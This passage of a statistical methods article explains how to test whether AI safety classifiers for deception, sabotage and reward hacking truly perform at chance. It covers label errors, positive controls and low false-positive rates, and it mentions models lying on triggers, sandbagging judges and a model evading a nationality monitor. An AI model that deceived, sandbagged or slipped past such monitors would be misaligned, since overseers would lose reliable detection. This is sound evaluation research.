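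One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answered scenarios from the DeceptionBench benchmark under prompts that did not ask for false answers. It rarely deceived, so the comparison for belief had only 27 flagged responses and 106 unflagged ones. The AUROC was 0.600, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.696, which fits a useless classifier and a fairly useful one about equally well. The implied 90% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.68, and its upper end is far above 0.55, the upper limit for a margin of 0.05 around chance.

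The result for commitment is easier to misread because its AUROC, from 27 flagged and 109 unflagged responses, was 0.504, almost exactly chance. But the 95% interval ran from 0.422 to 0.587, which implies a 90% interval of about 0.435 to 0.573. With a standard error of about 0.042, no estimate could have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05.

The formula for untied scores gives a standard error of 0.062. The published interval is probably narrower because the reports fall into ten categories, which produces many ties. When both classes have the same distribution, ties multiply the variance by roughly 1 − Σp³, where the p's are the shares of outputs at each score. Six equally common scores reduce the variance by only 3%, but if 80% of the outputs share one score, the variance falls by about half. Heavy ties also limit how far the AUROC can move from 0.5, so a margin chosen for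 untied scores may be too wide.

Asad and colleagues do not claim equivalence. They note that GPT-OSS-20B produced few flagged responses and base their main analysis on other models. For one of these, Qwen3-32B, 117 flagged and 129 unflagged responses were enough to show that belief performs above chance, with an AUROC of 0.884 (95% interval 0.842 to 0.922). Samples of that size cannot establish chance performance at a margin of 0.05. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.522 with 165 flagged and 126 unflagged responses, but its 95% interval of 0.453 to 0.594 extended past the upper limit of 0.55.

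With the same mix of about one flagged response in five, 80% power would require about 1,760 scored responses, including 358 flagged ones. Repeated answers to one scenario are not independent, and DeceptionBench has only 300 scenarios, so researchers would have to write new ones. They would also have to allow for missing scores. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 33 flagged responses with usable token probabilities, only 27 had a usable belief report. At that rate, researchers would need about 440 flagged responses to get 358 usable ones. Shrestha and Dahal recommend making this allowance separately for each class, which matters here because the number of unflagged responses fell much more sharply, from 256 to 106.

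### Sampling where the behaviour is common

The simplest way to get more positives is enriched sampling, which means looking for outputs where the behaviour is likely. This is legitimate because the AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, so its value doesn't depend on whether positives make up half of the sample or a thousandth of it. Shrestha and Dahal point out that this holds only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. They advise setting fixed quotas for each class and justifying the range of cases.

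Transluce's findings suggest that a researcher studying coding agents would find more evasion per label by sampling only sessions with explicit review rules. Many sessions have no review process, so the agent has nothing to evade.

The researcher would then have to take the negatives from sessions with review rules too, because otherwise a classifier could separate the classes by detecting the rules. Even with matched negatives, the result would apply only to evasion of explicit rules, and an agent that skips an unwritten check might look different. If half of all evasion involved unwritten checks and the classifier had an AUROC of 0.70 on that half, its overall AUROC would be 0.60 even if it performed at chance on evasion of explicit rules.

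### Prompting or training the behaviour in

Researchers can also produce positive examples on demand by instructing or training a model to deceive. This makes it easy to collect hundreds of them, but they may not resemble natural ones.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence. A prompted model may be playing a role rather than deceiving strategically. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the system prompts from a common honesty benchmark and asked who was likely to have written them, it often named an AI safety researcher, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real users.

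Some prompted positives are barely deceptive. In an early version of another dataset, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. A model counts as deceptive if it gives the wrong letter to a question it can normally answer. But Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately.

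Prompted deception is often easier to detect than unprompted deception. When Asad and colleagues combined prompts that requested false answers with prompts that did not, GPT-OSS-20B's belief reports separated flagged from unflagged answers with an AUROC of 0.992 on a benchmark of ethical dilemmas. For the unprompted deception described above, the AUROC was 0.600. Part of the gap exists because the score also reflects which prompt the model received. Using prompted deception in an equivalence test errs on the cautious side, because easy positives make the test fail to show chance performance, but researchers learn little about the harder cases.

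Training can cause the opposite and more dangerous error. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger may be acting on a conditioned reflex, without intending to deceive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on both prompted and trained lying, and they raise the related concern that trained models may not hold the beliefs they nominally lie about. A detector that looks for a conflict between a model's beliefs and its statements would then find none.

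Asad and colleagues tested published models that others had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. For a version of Qwen2.5-72B whose trigger was a female first name, the average reported belief was 0.87 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones. Belief, commitment and token probabilities all separated the two at about chance. In the five other trained models they analysed, low belief or low commitment identified the false answers with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.85. A researcher who had tested only this Qwen2.5-72B model might have concluded that belief reports are useless, although they worked well for detecting unprompted deception by Qwen3-32B.

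A test on prompted or trained positives can support a claim about those positives. To extend that claim to natural behaviour, researchers need to check it against some natural positives, even if there are too few for a separate equivalence test.

### Screening with another classifier

When labels are expensive, a cheap screening model can select which outputs people label. Suppose one output in 1,000 is sabotaged, and the model flags 60% of sabotaged outputs and 2% of honest ones. To find 286 sabotaged outputs, the model would need to screen about 477,000 outputs, and people would label the roughly 9,800 it flagged. Without screening, people would need to label about 286,000.

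The cost is that the screening model misses 40% of the positives, and these may differ from the ones it finds. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups, weighted by their shares. If the tested classifier is exactly at chance on the positives that the screen found, the overall AUROC is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (AUROC on missed positives)

which could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. To guarantee a value between 0.45 and 0.55 without knowing anything about the missed positives, the screen can miss at most 10% of them.

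The missed positives are unlikely to be a random sample. Transluce found that its judge caught active misbehaviour more easily than "lying by omission", which required checking the whole transcript. Smith and colleagues describe a similar problem when researchers label deception by reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Any deception the model doesn't write down is then labelled honest, so the study cannot show how a detector handles it. Asad and colleagues' labels share this limitation because GPT-5-Nano relied on the written reasoning.

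Researchers can also label a random sample of the outputs the screen did not flag and give more weight to any positives they find there. This removes the bias but can also remove most of the precision. In the example, the roughly 467,000 unflagged outputs contain about 191 positives, so labelling 10,000 of these outputs would find about four positives, each weighted to count as 47. Because those four carry so much weight, the weighted sample of 290 positives would be only about as informative as 25 unweighted ones. Improving the screen helps more than labelling a larger sample of the unflagged outputs.

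If researchers compare flagged positives only with flagged negatives, every output in the comparison has features that the screening model flags. A tested classifier that relies on the same features will then perform closer to chance than it does on ordinary outputs.

### Pooling outputs from several models

Combining positives from several AI systems gives a larger sample when each produces only a few, but it works badly when the systems misbehave at very different rates. A classifier's score can then rise or fall because it recognises the system instead of the behaviour.

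*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measured deception by seven models on software engineering tasks. Each model gave 120 responses to tasks where deception was tempting but not requested. Of the 840 responses, 419 were deceptive, but Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in only 4 of its 120 and GPT-5.5 in 3. These two models supplied 7 of the deceptive responses and 233 of the 421 non-deceptive ones. A classifier that detected only whether a response came from one of these two models would have a pooled AUROC of 0.77.

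The same effect can hide a real signal. Suppose 80% of model A's outputs and 20% of model B's are bad, with equal numbers of outputs from each model. A classifier has an AUROC of 0.60 within each model, but it scores all of model B's outputs 0.6 standard deviations higher, perhaps because of B's style. The pooled AUROC is then almost exactly 0.50, and with enough data the classifier would pass an equivalence test it should fail.

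Pooling across prompts has the same problem. Asad and colleagues found that the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's commitment score on DeceptionBench rose from 0.732 to 0.793 when they added responses to prompts that asked for false answers. They warn that the pooled figure partly measures which prompt produced the response.

The remedy is to compare each positive only with negatives from the same model and prompt, and then average the results. This keeps differences between models or prompts from being mistaken for detection of the behaviour, but it doesn't add positives. Claude Opus 4.8 has only four, which contribute very little to the average and cannot support a separate claim about that model.

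### Planned looks at the data

Researchers who collect positives slowly will want to check the results along the way. If they run TOST at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, a classifier on the edge of the margin passes at least one of the two looks up to about 8% of the time. They therefore have to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them.

Allowing a study to stop early for equivalence may not reduce its average sample size, because the confidence interval is still wide at the halfway point. Suppose researchers test at the 2.5% level halfway through and again at the end. To keep 80% power at the final test, they would have to increase the maximum sample by 23%, and a classifier at chance would pass at halfway only 26% of the time. On average, the study would be slightly larger than one with a single test.

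Planned looks are more useful for abandoning a study that will fail. For example, the researchers could agree to stop if the halfway estimate lies outside the margin. With a margin of 0.05 and 80% power, this rule would halt 98% of studies of a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.60, saving half of the labelling in each. It would also halt about 4% of studies of a classifier at chance, but many of those would have failed anyway, so it reduces power by only about one percentage point. The rule cannot increase the rate of false claims of equivalence, because it can only prevent a study from passing.

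Reusing pilot data in the final test raises a similar issue. The sample size then depends on the pilot's results, so researchers would have to check separately that the error rate stays at 5%. This check may be worth the effort when positives are rare, because discarding a pilot means losing positives that are hard to replace. Teams that cannot plan in advance when they will look at the data can use e-values, which require a larger sample, as described earlier.

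### Planning by simulation

The power formula assumes independent outputs, a known standard error and a particular spread of scores. When these assumptions are doubtful, researchers can simulate the whole study. Riesthuis and colleagues provide a tutorial, an R package called ROCpower and a web app for doing this. The procedure for one classifier has five steps:

1. Choose normal distributions for the positives' and negatives' scores, with equal or unequal spread, that produce the AUROC to be tested.
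2. Set the number of positives and negatives.
3. Draw a dataset from these distributions, and convert the scores to ratings if the real study will use a rating scale.
4. Compute the AUROC and its 90% interval with DeLong's method, and record whether the interval lies inside the margin.
5. Repeat the last two steps, 1,000 times by default. The share of intervals inside the margin is the power.

In one example, 100 participants who have drunk alcohol each see two words from a list they have studied and two new words, and rate from 1 to 6 how confident they are that each word is old. This gives 200 ratings per class. The researchers want to show that the participants' ability to tell old words from new ones is negligible, and they set 0.60 as the smallest AUROC that would matter. The simulated power is 93% if the true AUROC is 0.50, and 80% if it is 0.53.

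The power formula gives 93% and 78% for the same design, close to the simulation results because both methods treat every rating as independent. Real participants use the scale differently from one another, and a monitor scores outputs differently depending on the prompt, so a planner with clustered data should simulate the clusters as well.

Simulation before a study begins can show how unequal spread in the scores affects power. If the positives' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as the negatives', with the same average, the true AUROC is still 0.5. But 286 positives now give only 56% power at a margin of 0.05, and reaching 80% takes about 417.

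The simulation should use the same interval method as the final analysis. In Shrestha and Dahal's example, the total sample needed for an 80% chance of success ranged from 570 to 714 depending on the method. The number of repetitions matters less. With 1,000 simulated studies, an estimated power of 80% is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 it is uncertain by about 0.8 points.

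Researchers should publish the code or all the settings for their power analysis so that others can check it. Riesthuis and colleagues cite a review of 239 eyewitness-memory experiments that used ROC curves. Only 65 reported a power analysis, most of these analyses were for a different statistical test, and only three included enough information to be reproduced in full.

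## Ruling out a broken test

A classifier can score near 0.5 because it cannot separate the classes or because something in the study hid the difference. Clinical researchers call a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists *assay sensitivity*. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that a trial without it will fail if it aims to show a difference, but may wrongly succeed if it aims to show none. Researchers who want to show no difference also have less incentive to prevent mistakes such as misclassified outcomes, because those mistakes make the treatments look more alike.

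In a drug trial, careless measurement widens the confidence interval, which makes equivalence harder to show. It has little of this effect on the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier has a true AUROC of 0.60 under the normal model, and a vague rating scale adds random noise with twice the spread of the scores. The AUROC drops to about 0.545, but its standard error with 286 positives and many negatives stays at about 0.017. Averaging several scores for each output removes much of this noise.

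### Label errors

Let a be the share of labelled positives that are really negatives, and b the share of labelled negatives that are really positives. If A is the true AUROC, a random pair of labelled outputs falls into one of four cases:

| The labelled positive is really | The labelled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
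| positive | positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| negative | negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| negative | positive | ab | 1 − A |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the shares, and subtracting ½ gives (A − ½) × [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab], which simplifies to

observed AUROC − ½ = (A − ½)(1 − a − b)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this in a different way in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. If half of the labelled positives are false and the negatives are clean, a true AUROC of 0.60 appears as 0.55.

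Half of the labelled positives can easily be false when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 is sabotaged, and a labeller catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest outputs. Among a million outputs, the labeller flags 900 sabotaged ones and 999 honest ones, so 53% of the labelled positives are false. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs, the false share rises to 92%. Even a perfect classifier would then have an observed AUROC of only 0.541, and with enough data it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05.

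Missed positives do much less harm here. Even if researchers used a random sample of unlabelled outputs as negatives, b would be only 0.001.

The remedy is to have careful reviewers relabel a random sample of the labelled positives. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, reverse the formula to recover the true AUROC, which requires knowing both error shares. Menon and colleagues point out that one cannot estimate those shares from the mislabelled data without further assumptions. The simplest correction for an equivalence test is to multiply the margin by 1 − a − b. If half of the positives are false, a margin of 0.05 becomes 0.025, and the study needs about four times as many outputs. The estimate of a is also uncertain. If reviewers relabel 100 positives and find 50 false, the true share could plausibly be 60%, which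 would reduce the margin to 0.02.

The formula assumes that mislabelled outputs score like random members of their true class. If the labeller flags honest outputs that look suspicious, and the classifier makes the same mistake, the labelling errors can raise the AUROC instead of lowering it.

Careful reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a positive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second model, which decides on them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might be planning to conceal something, or only have a reflex to write critically about some groups. Prompts can change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. A detector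 of strategic deception might be right to ignore such cases, but each one labelled as deceptive would push its AUROC towards 0.5. Smith and colleagues suggest testing the model in closely related scenarios to see whether its behaviour changes with its beliefs.

### Signals that cancel

Suppose sabotaged outputs are shorter than honest ones in one coding project and longer in another, and a classifier gives short outputs high scores. Its AUROC might be 0.7 in the first project and 0.3 in the second. If each project supplies half of the sabotaged outputs and the honest outputs have similar lengths in both, the overall AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. But anyone who knows which project an output came from can reverse the scores for the second project and get an AUROC of 0.7 in both.

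Comparing each positive only with negatives from its own source prevents the pooling errors described earlier, but it doesn't help here because 0.7 and 0.3 still average to 0.5. Researchers have to look at each source separately.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) shows how much a detector's performance can vary between kinds of behaviour. It tests language models as detectors of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task. GPT-5 Nano was correct on only 58% of cases where a model had tampered with its reward, while four stronger detectors reached 98% to 100%. On cases where a model had manipulated the test environment, GPT-5 Nano did better than all four, at 79%, although there were at most 43 examples. Its AUROC doesn't show this pattern, either pooled across all sources (0.817) or averaged over them (0.857).

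The strictest remedy is to run TOST on every source and declare equivalence only if every source passes. This needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that TOST itself needs none, but it takes a lot of data. With five sources, a margin of 0.05 and unlimited negatives, each source needs about 447 positives for an 80% chance that all five pass, compared with 286 for a single test.

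Checking for large cancellations takes much less data. If two sources supply 143 positives each, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.034. AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 would be unmistakably different, and an ordinary test would detect even a difference between 0.56 and 0.44 about 94% of the time. But researchers can only check the groups they think of, so a signal may still cancel across a feature nobody recorded.

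### Constant and tied scores

A judge that answers "honest" to everything has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is tied. Every placement value is 0.5, so DeLong's standard error is zero, and every bootstrap sample also gives an AUROC of 0.5. The 90% interval runs from 0.500 to 0.500 and fits inside any equivalence margin, so TOST passes, even though the scores contain no information about whether the judge could separate the classes if it answered differently.

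Scores that are nearly constant cause a milder version of this problem. If a share t of pairs is tied, and the positive wins a share W of the remaining pairs, then

AUROC − ½ = (1 − t)(W − ½)

With 90% of pairs tied, an AUROC of 0.51 means that the positive wins 60% of the pairs in which the scores differ.

Wellek and Hampel's version of the equivalence test, described earlier, uses W instead of the AUROC. *Distribution-free two-sample equivalence test for tied data*, its R documentation by Wellek and Ziegler, includes an example with scores of 1, 2 or 3 for groups of 10 and 12. Of the 120 pairs, the first group wins 39, loses 35 and ties 46. The AUROC is (39 + 23)/120, or 0.517, while W is 39/74, or 0.527. Wellek and Hampel found that the test loses power as ties increase, which is appropriate because fewer pairs then carry information. If every pair is tied, W is 0/0 and the test gives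 no result.

W and the AUROC measure different things, so researchers should report both. If a monitor flags 2% of sabotaged outputs and no honest ones, its AUROC is only 0.51 because it barely helps with overall ranking, but its W is 1 because its few flags are always right.

Researchers can check whether the scores are too coarse by counting the distinct values and calculating the share of tied pairs. If they are, researchers can get a finer score from the same classifier, such as the probability it assigns to the word "sabotaged" or a stated confidence from 0 to 100.

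### Lost inputs, lost answers and weak judges

A pipeline may cut long transcripts to fit a judge's input limit. If a share q of the sabotaged transcripts lose the part containing the sabotage, they look honest to the judge. This has the same effect as mislabelling them, so the AUROC's excess over 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. Comparing the AUROC on short and long transcripts may reveal the problem. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of cutting them. This avoids the bias, but the results apply only to shorter transcripts.

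Answers can also get lost, for example when a judge replies in the wrong format or runs out of space before giving a verdict. Suppose 30% of the answers in each class are unreadable and the software gives them all the lowest score. Only 49% of pairs then have two real scores, and the other pairs average out to ½, so a true AUROC of 0.60 appears as 0.549. Dropping the unreadable answers avoids this bias if failures are unrelated to the scores, but not if the hardest or most revealing outputs cause the failures. Researchers should therefore report failures separately for each class and show the result both with unreadable answers scored lowest and with them dropped. Quan and colleagues report the number of readable answers from each model, which was at least 4,993 of 5,021 for the five models tested on every source.

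A judge may also be able to do the task but have a poor prompt. In Quan and colleagues' experiments, removing the thinking text from the input raised Qwen3.5-4B's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. No single format was best for both models, so a claim that a judge performs at chance is much stronger if researchers first tuned its prompt and input format on separate data with known answers.

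A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If it gives wrong answers on purpose, its AUROC falls below 0.5, and the lower of the two one-sided tests can detect this. But if it answers at random, the result looks the same as if it had tried and failed. Bored or rushed human raters can produce the same result.

### The masked-introspection study

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports an unusually tight equivalence result, and several of these problems affect how to interpret it. The study tested whether language models can detect when someone has altered their internal activity. While a model read a question from a standard benchmark, Ferrara altered its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at one point and then asked the model whether its computation had changed. A matched "sham" run used the same question but altered nothing.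 The classifier is the model's own report, with altered runs as positives and sham runs as negatives.

The study covered eight openly available models and over 78,000 measurements. The main equivalence test used 11,216 matched pairs of runs from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Their yes-or-no reports had a pooled AUROC of about 0.5007. Ferrara reported the tightest margins the data supported, 0.11 percentage points at p < 0.05 and 0.15 points at p < 0.0001, rather than setting a margin in advance. A margin of 0.10 points failed (p = 0.081).

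Ferrara checked in two ways that the procedure could detect a signal. The first check used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report alterations of this kind. The model answered correctly on all 100 altered and 100 sham runs, for an AUROC near 1.0, even though the alterations were absent from its training. The bootstrap interval for the AUROC was a single point because there were no errors to resample, and Ferrara notes that the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

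The second check used linear probes to test whether the altered activations contained the information. On 48 held-out examples per model, the probes were 95.8% accurate for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. Ferrara shuffled the labels and retrained 200 times, and never matched either result. Probes at later layers made no errors. So the information was present, and it persisted to layers close to the model's output.

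But the bound is much tighter than 11,216 pairs would normally allow. If the scores were independent and had no ties, the standard error would be about 0.39 percentage points, and the tightest supportable margin would be about 0.63 points, even with an estimate of exactly 0.5. The published margins imply a standard error of only about 0.022 points.

Tied answers explain the difference. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC's excess over 0.5 is half the difference between the two classes' rates of answering "yes". The rates differed by 0.0014, so the 11,216 altered runs produced only about 16 more reports of a change than the sham runs. If the matched pairs are independent, a standard error of 0.022 points means that the two answers differed in only about 24 pairs. The table shows the bound under different assumptions, with the observed excess of 0.07 points added.

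| Assumption about the answers | Standard error, percentage points | Bound at the 5% level, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, independent scores | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Independent yes-or-no answers, half of them "yes" | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Matched answers that differ in 24 pairs | 0.022 | 0.11 |

The bound is tight mainly because each model gave almost the same answer every time; the yes-or-no format by itself accounts for little of the tightness. In a smaller set of trials with all eight models, Qwen always said that nothing had changed, while Mistral said that something had changed in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. Ferrara warns that when a model's answers never vary, a zero-width interval shows a lack of variation, not a precise zero. The warning applies less strongly to the pooled bound, which is good evidence that alterations hardly ever affect the yes-or-no answer. But the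 few answers that were affected may not have been random. If 24 pairs differed and the net difference was 16, then in about 20 of those pairs the model reported a change in the altered run and not in the sham run.

The published bound applies only to pairs in which both answers were readable, because Ferrara's main analysis dropped the rest. Counting unreadable answers as "no change" instead moved d′, a measure of separation in standard deviations, from 0.004 to −0.122. Scaling the AUROC in the same proportion would put it at about 0.48, more than ten times as far from 0.5 as the bound allows. Ferrara attributes the shift to altered runs producing more unreadable answers, and therefore doesn't treat either sign of d′ as evidence about what the models can detect.

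Qwen's stated confidence gave some indication of whether a run had been altered. In the smaller set of trials, its average confidence that nothing had changed was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. This confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723), while the yes-or-no answer stayed at exactly 0.500. Qwen's AUROC was the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for that selection, so the true value may be lower. Still, a researcher who recorded only the yes-or-no answer would have missed the difference, so Ferrara limits the finding of chance performance to that answer.

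### What a positive control should resemble

A *positive control* is a case known to be separable, which researchers use to show that the test procedure can detect separation. According to the EMA's draft guideline, the most direct way to assess a trial's assay sensitivity is to include both a placebo and an established drug, and researchers should plan the assessment in the protocol. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to run the control alongside the real test, with the same prompt, input limit, answer-reading software and scoring rules. If the control fails, researchers following Ferrara's rules can conclude only that the procedure was insensitive.

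The control should also use the classifier being tested where possible. Ferrara's fine-tuned model shows that the procedure can register a correct report, but not that the original models understood the question. Its AUROC was near 1.0, so it also doesn't show whether the procedure would register a weak signal. Qi and colleagues' control has the same limitation because its bugs were obviously artificial.

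A better set of controls is graded, with some effects close to the equivalence margin. The label-error formula provides an easy way to make them. Suppose the classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 on some blatant examples of sabotage. Researchers can mix these with honest outputs, label the whole mixture positive, and test it against other honest outputs:

| Share of blatant sabotage in the mixture | Expected AUROC |
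|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.60 |
| 12.5% | 0.55 |

With 286 outputs in the mixture and many negatives, an ordinary test should detect the 0.55 control about four times out of five. The control should pass the equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 at most about 5% of the time. If it passes more often over repeated draws, the interval is probably too narrow or the pipeline is losing some of the signal.

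The positives in a diluted control are all still blatant, and a classifier that finds them may miss subtler ones. Researchers also need controls in which every positive is weaker, such as sabotage that affects one line of code instead of ten. They can then report the weakest version the classifier detects. Ferrara's study used several strengths of alteration on the two main models, and these could serve this purpose if some strengths produced reports above chance.

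The controls should appear unmarked and in random order among the real cases. Otherwise a sandbagging judge could answer the controls properly and guess on everything else, and a human rater might concentrate only on the obvious cases.

The rule for passing a control also needs care. Ferrara's original criterion for the shuffled-label check on the probes required that no shuffled result exceed chance by more than 10 percentage points. The largest of 200 shuffled results will usually exceed the largest of five, so running the check with more shuffles made it more likely to fail. Ferrara reported the failure and instead compared the probes with the whole distribution of shuffled results.

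A positive control cannot reveal mistakes that affect only the real data. Its labels are correct by construction, so it will pass even if half of the real positives are mislabelled. Also, a signal that cancels across sources in the real data may not cancel in the control.

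## Checking for outputs caught at very low false-positive rates

A classifier with a chance-level AUROC can still identify some bad outputs with certainty. The AUROC averages over every threshold, but people who monitor for rare behaviour work at very low false-positive rates, at the left end of the ROC curve. Passing an equivalence test on the AUROC therefore puts almost no constraint on performance at those rates.

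### How an AUROC of 0.5 can hide certain detection

Suppose 5% of sabotaged outputs contain a telltale function call and score above every honest output. Another 5% are unusually tidy and score below every honest output. The remaining 90% have the same distribution of scores as the honest outputs. The AUROC is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × ½ = 0.5

This is exactly chance performance, yet a threshold just above the highest score of any honest output catches 5% of the sabotaged outputs with no false positives. With 343 sabotaged outputs and plenty of honest ones, this monitor would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 about 80% of the time.

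In general, if a share e of positives score above every negative, a share f score below every negative, and the rest look like negatives, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (e − f)/2

When no positives score below all the negatives, this becomes 0.5 + e/2, so a classifier can catch 10% of positives with no false alarms and still be within a margin of 0.05. It can catch far more if the scores are distributed more unusually, as in the earlier example of a classifier with an AUROC of 0.5 that catches half of the positives with no false alarms.

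The table applies this to a million outputs, of which 1,000 are sabotaged. The third row uses normally distributed scores with equal spread.

| Classifier | AUROC | Sabotaged outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of positives above every negative, 5% below | 0.50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% of positives above every negative, none below | 0.55 | 100 | 0 |
| Normal scores, threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.55 | 2 | 999 |
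| Random flags on 0.1% of outputs | 0.50 | 1 | 999 |

Two of these monitors have an AUROC of 0.55, but one catches 100 cases of sabotage with no false alarms, while the other catches two cases and raises a thousand false alarms.

### The same problem in privacy research

Privacy researchers met this problem in *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Members of the training set are the positives. Many early papers judged these attacks by their accuracy or AUROC, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that both measures are wrong for the purpose. They compared two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses on the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time on everyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the one that identifies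 some users perfectly is a threat to anybody. (The paper puts its AUROC at about 51%. By the formula above, it would be 50.05%.)

The reverse pattern appeared in a real attack that predicts an example was in the training set if the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, the attack was 60% accurate on a balanced set of members and non-members, but it caught no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and did no better than chance at any rate below 20%. Its advantage over chance came entirely from identifying non-members. The 1% of images with the highest error were all non-members, as predicted, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest error were members.

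Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes so that the left end is visible. Five years later, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, describe this as a consensus. Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBoost*, treat the AUROC as supplementary and lead with true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. Against one image classifier, these measures ranked two attacks differently. An existing attack had a higher AUROC than their new one (0.675 versus 0.653) but caught only 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while the new attack caught 30.5%.

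Two measures can rank two attacks in the same order but show different gaps between them. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the mean AUROC rose from 0.816 for an older attack to 0.878 for a new one. At a 1% false-positive rate, the older attack caught 3–10% of members, depending on the kind of text, and the new one caught 15–40%.

The detection rate at a low false-positive rate is often close to what the AUROC would predict. *EL-MIA* (2025) looked for sensitive entities in the training data of language models. With the smallest model, a simple attack had an AUROC of 0.509 and caught 5.4% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. If the scores of members and non-members were normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would give 5.3%, so there is no sign of a group of members that the attack recognises with confidence.

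Jebreel and colleagues add a warning about base rates. If p is the share of positives among all outputs, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose one output in 1,000 is sabotaged and a monitor catches 5% of sabotage at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is 50 times better than chance, but only about 5% of its flags are correct. For 95% of them to be correct, which is the standard that Jebreel and colleagues set for attacks, the monitor could flag fewer than three of the 999,000 honest outputs.

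### A study of safety probes

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report both measures for safety classifiers. They trained five kinds of probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on deception and other behaviours. Their main test of deception outside the training distribution combined two datasets, with 398 deceptive examples and 398 honest ones.

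The weakest probe, a logistic regression on the last token of the text, had an AUROC of 0.571 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.61). At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 2.3% of the deceptive examples. If the scores for both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, this AUROC would imply a rate of 1.9%, so the detection rate at this threshold is again roughly what the AUROC implies.

Other probes in the study don't follow that pattern. In the larger of the two deception datasets, one probe had an AUROC of 0.669 but caught only 1.1% of deceptive examples, while another with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.657 caught 4.9%. On sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, one probe had an AUROC of 0.802 but caught 1.8%. So weak detection at very low false-positive rates doesn't imply chance performance on average either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a milder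 case, in which a monitor for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold certified to keep the false-positive rate below 5%.

The 2.3% is imprecise because it comes from 9 of 398 deceptive examples, and an exact 90% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.9%. A 1% false-positive rate also allows at most three false alarms in 398 honest examples. After three false alarms, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.9%.

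Bajwa and Poesio don't report the rate for any test set with fewer than 100 negatives, because a single false alarm would already exceed 1%. One hundred negatives is a sensible minimum for calculating the rate but not enough to establish it, because a threshold with no false alarms among them could still have a true false-positive rate of 3%.

### Bounding the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate

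The most direct way to test the tail is to fix a false-positive rate and put an upper bound on the true-positive rate at that point. The two rates are equal for a classifier at chance, so researchers might try to show that the classifier catches less than 2% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%.

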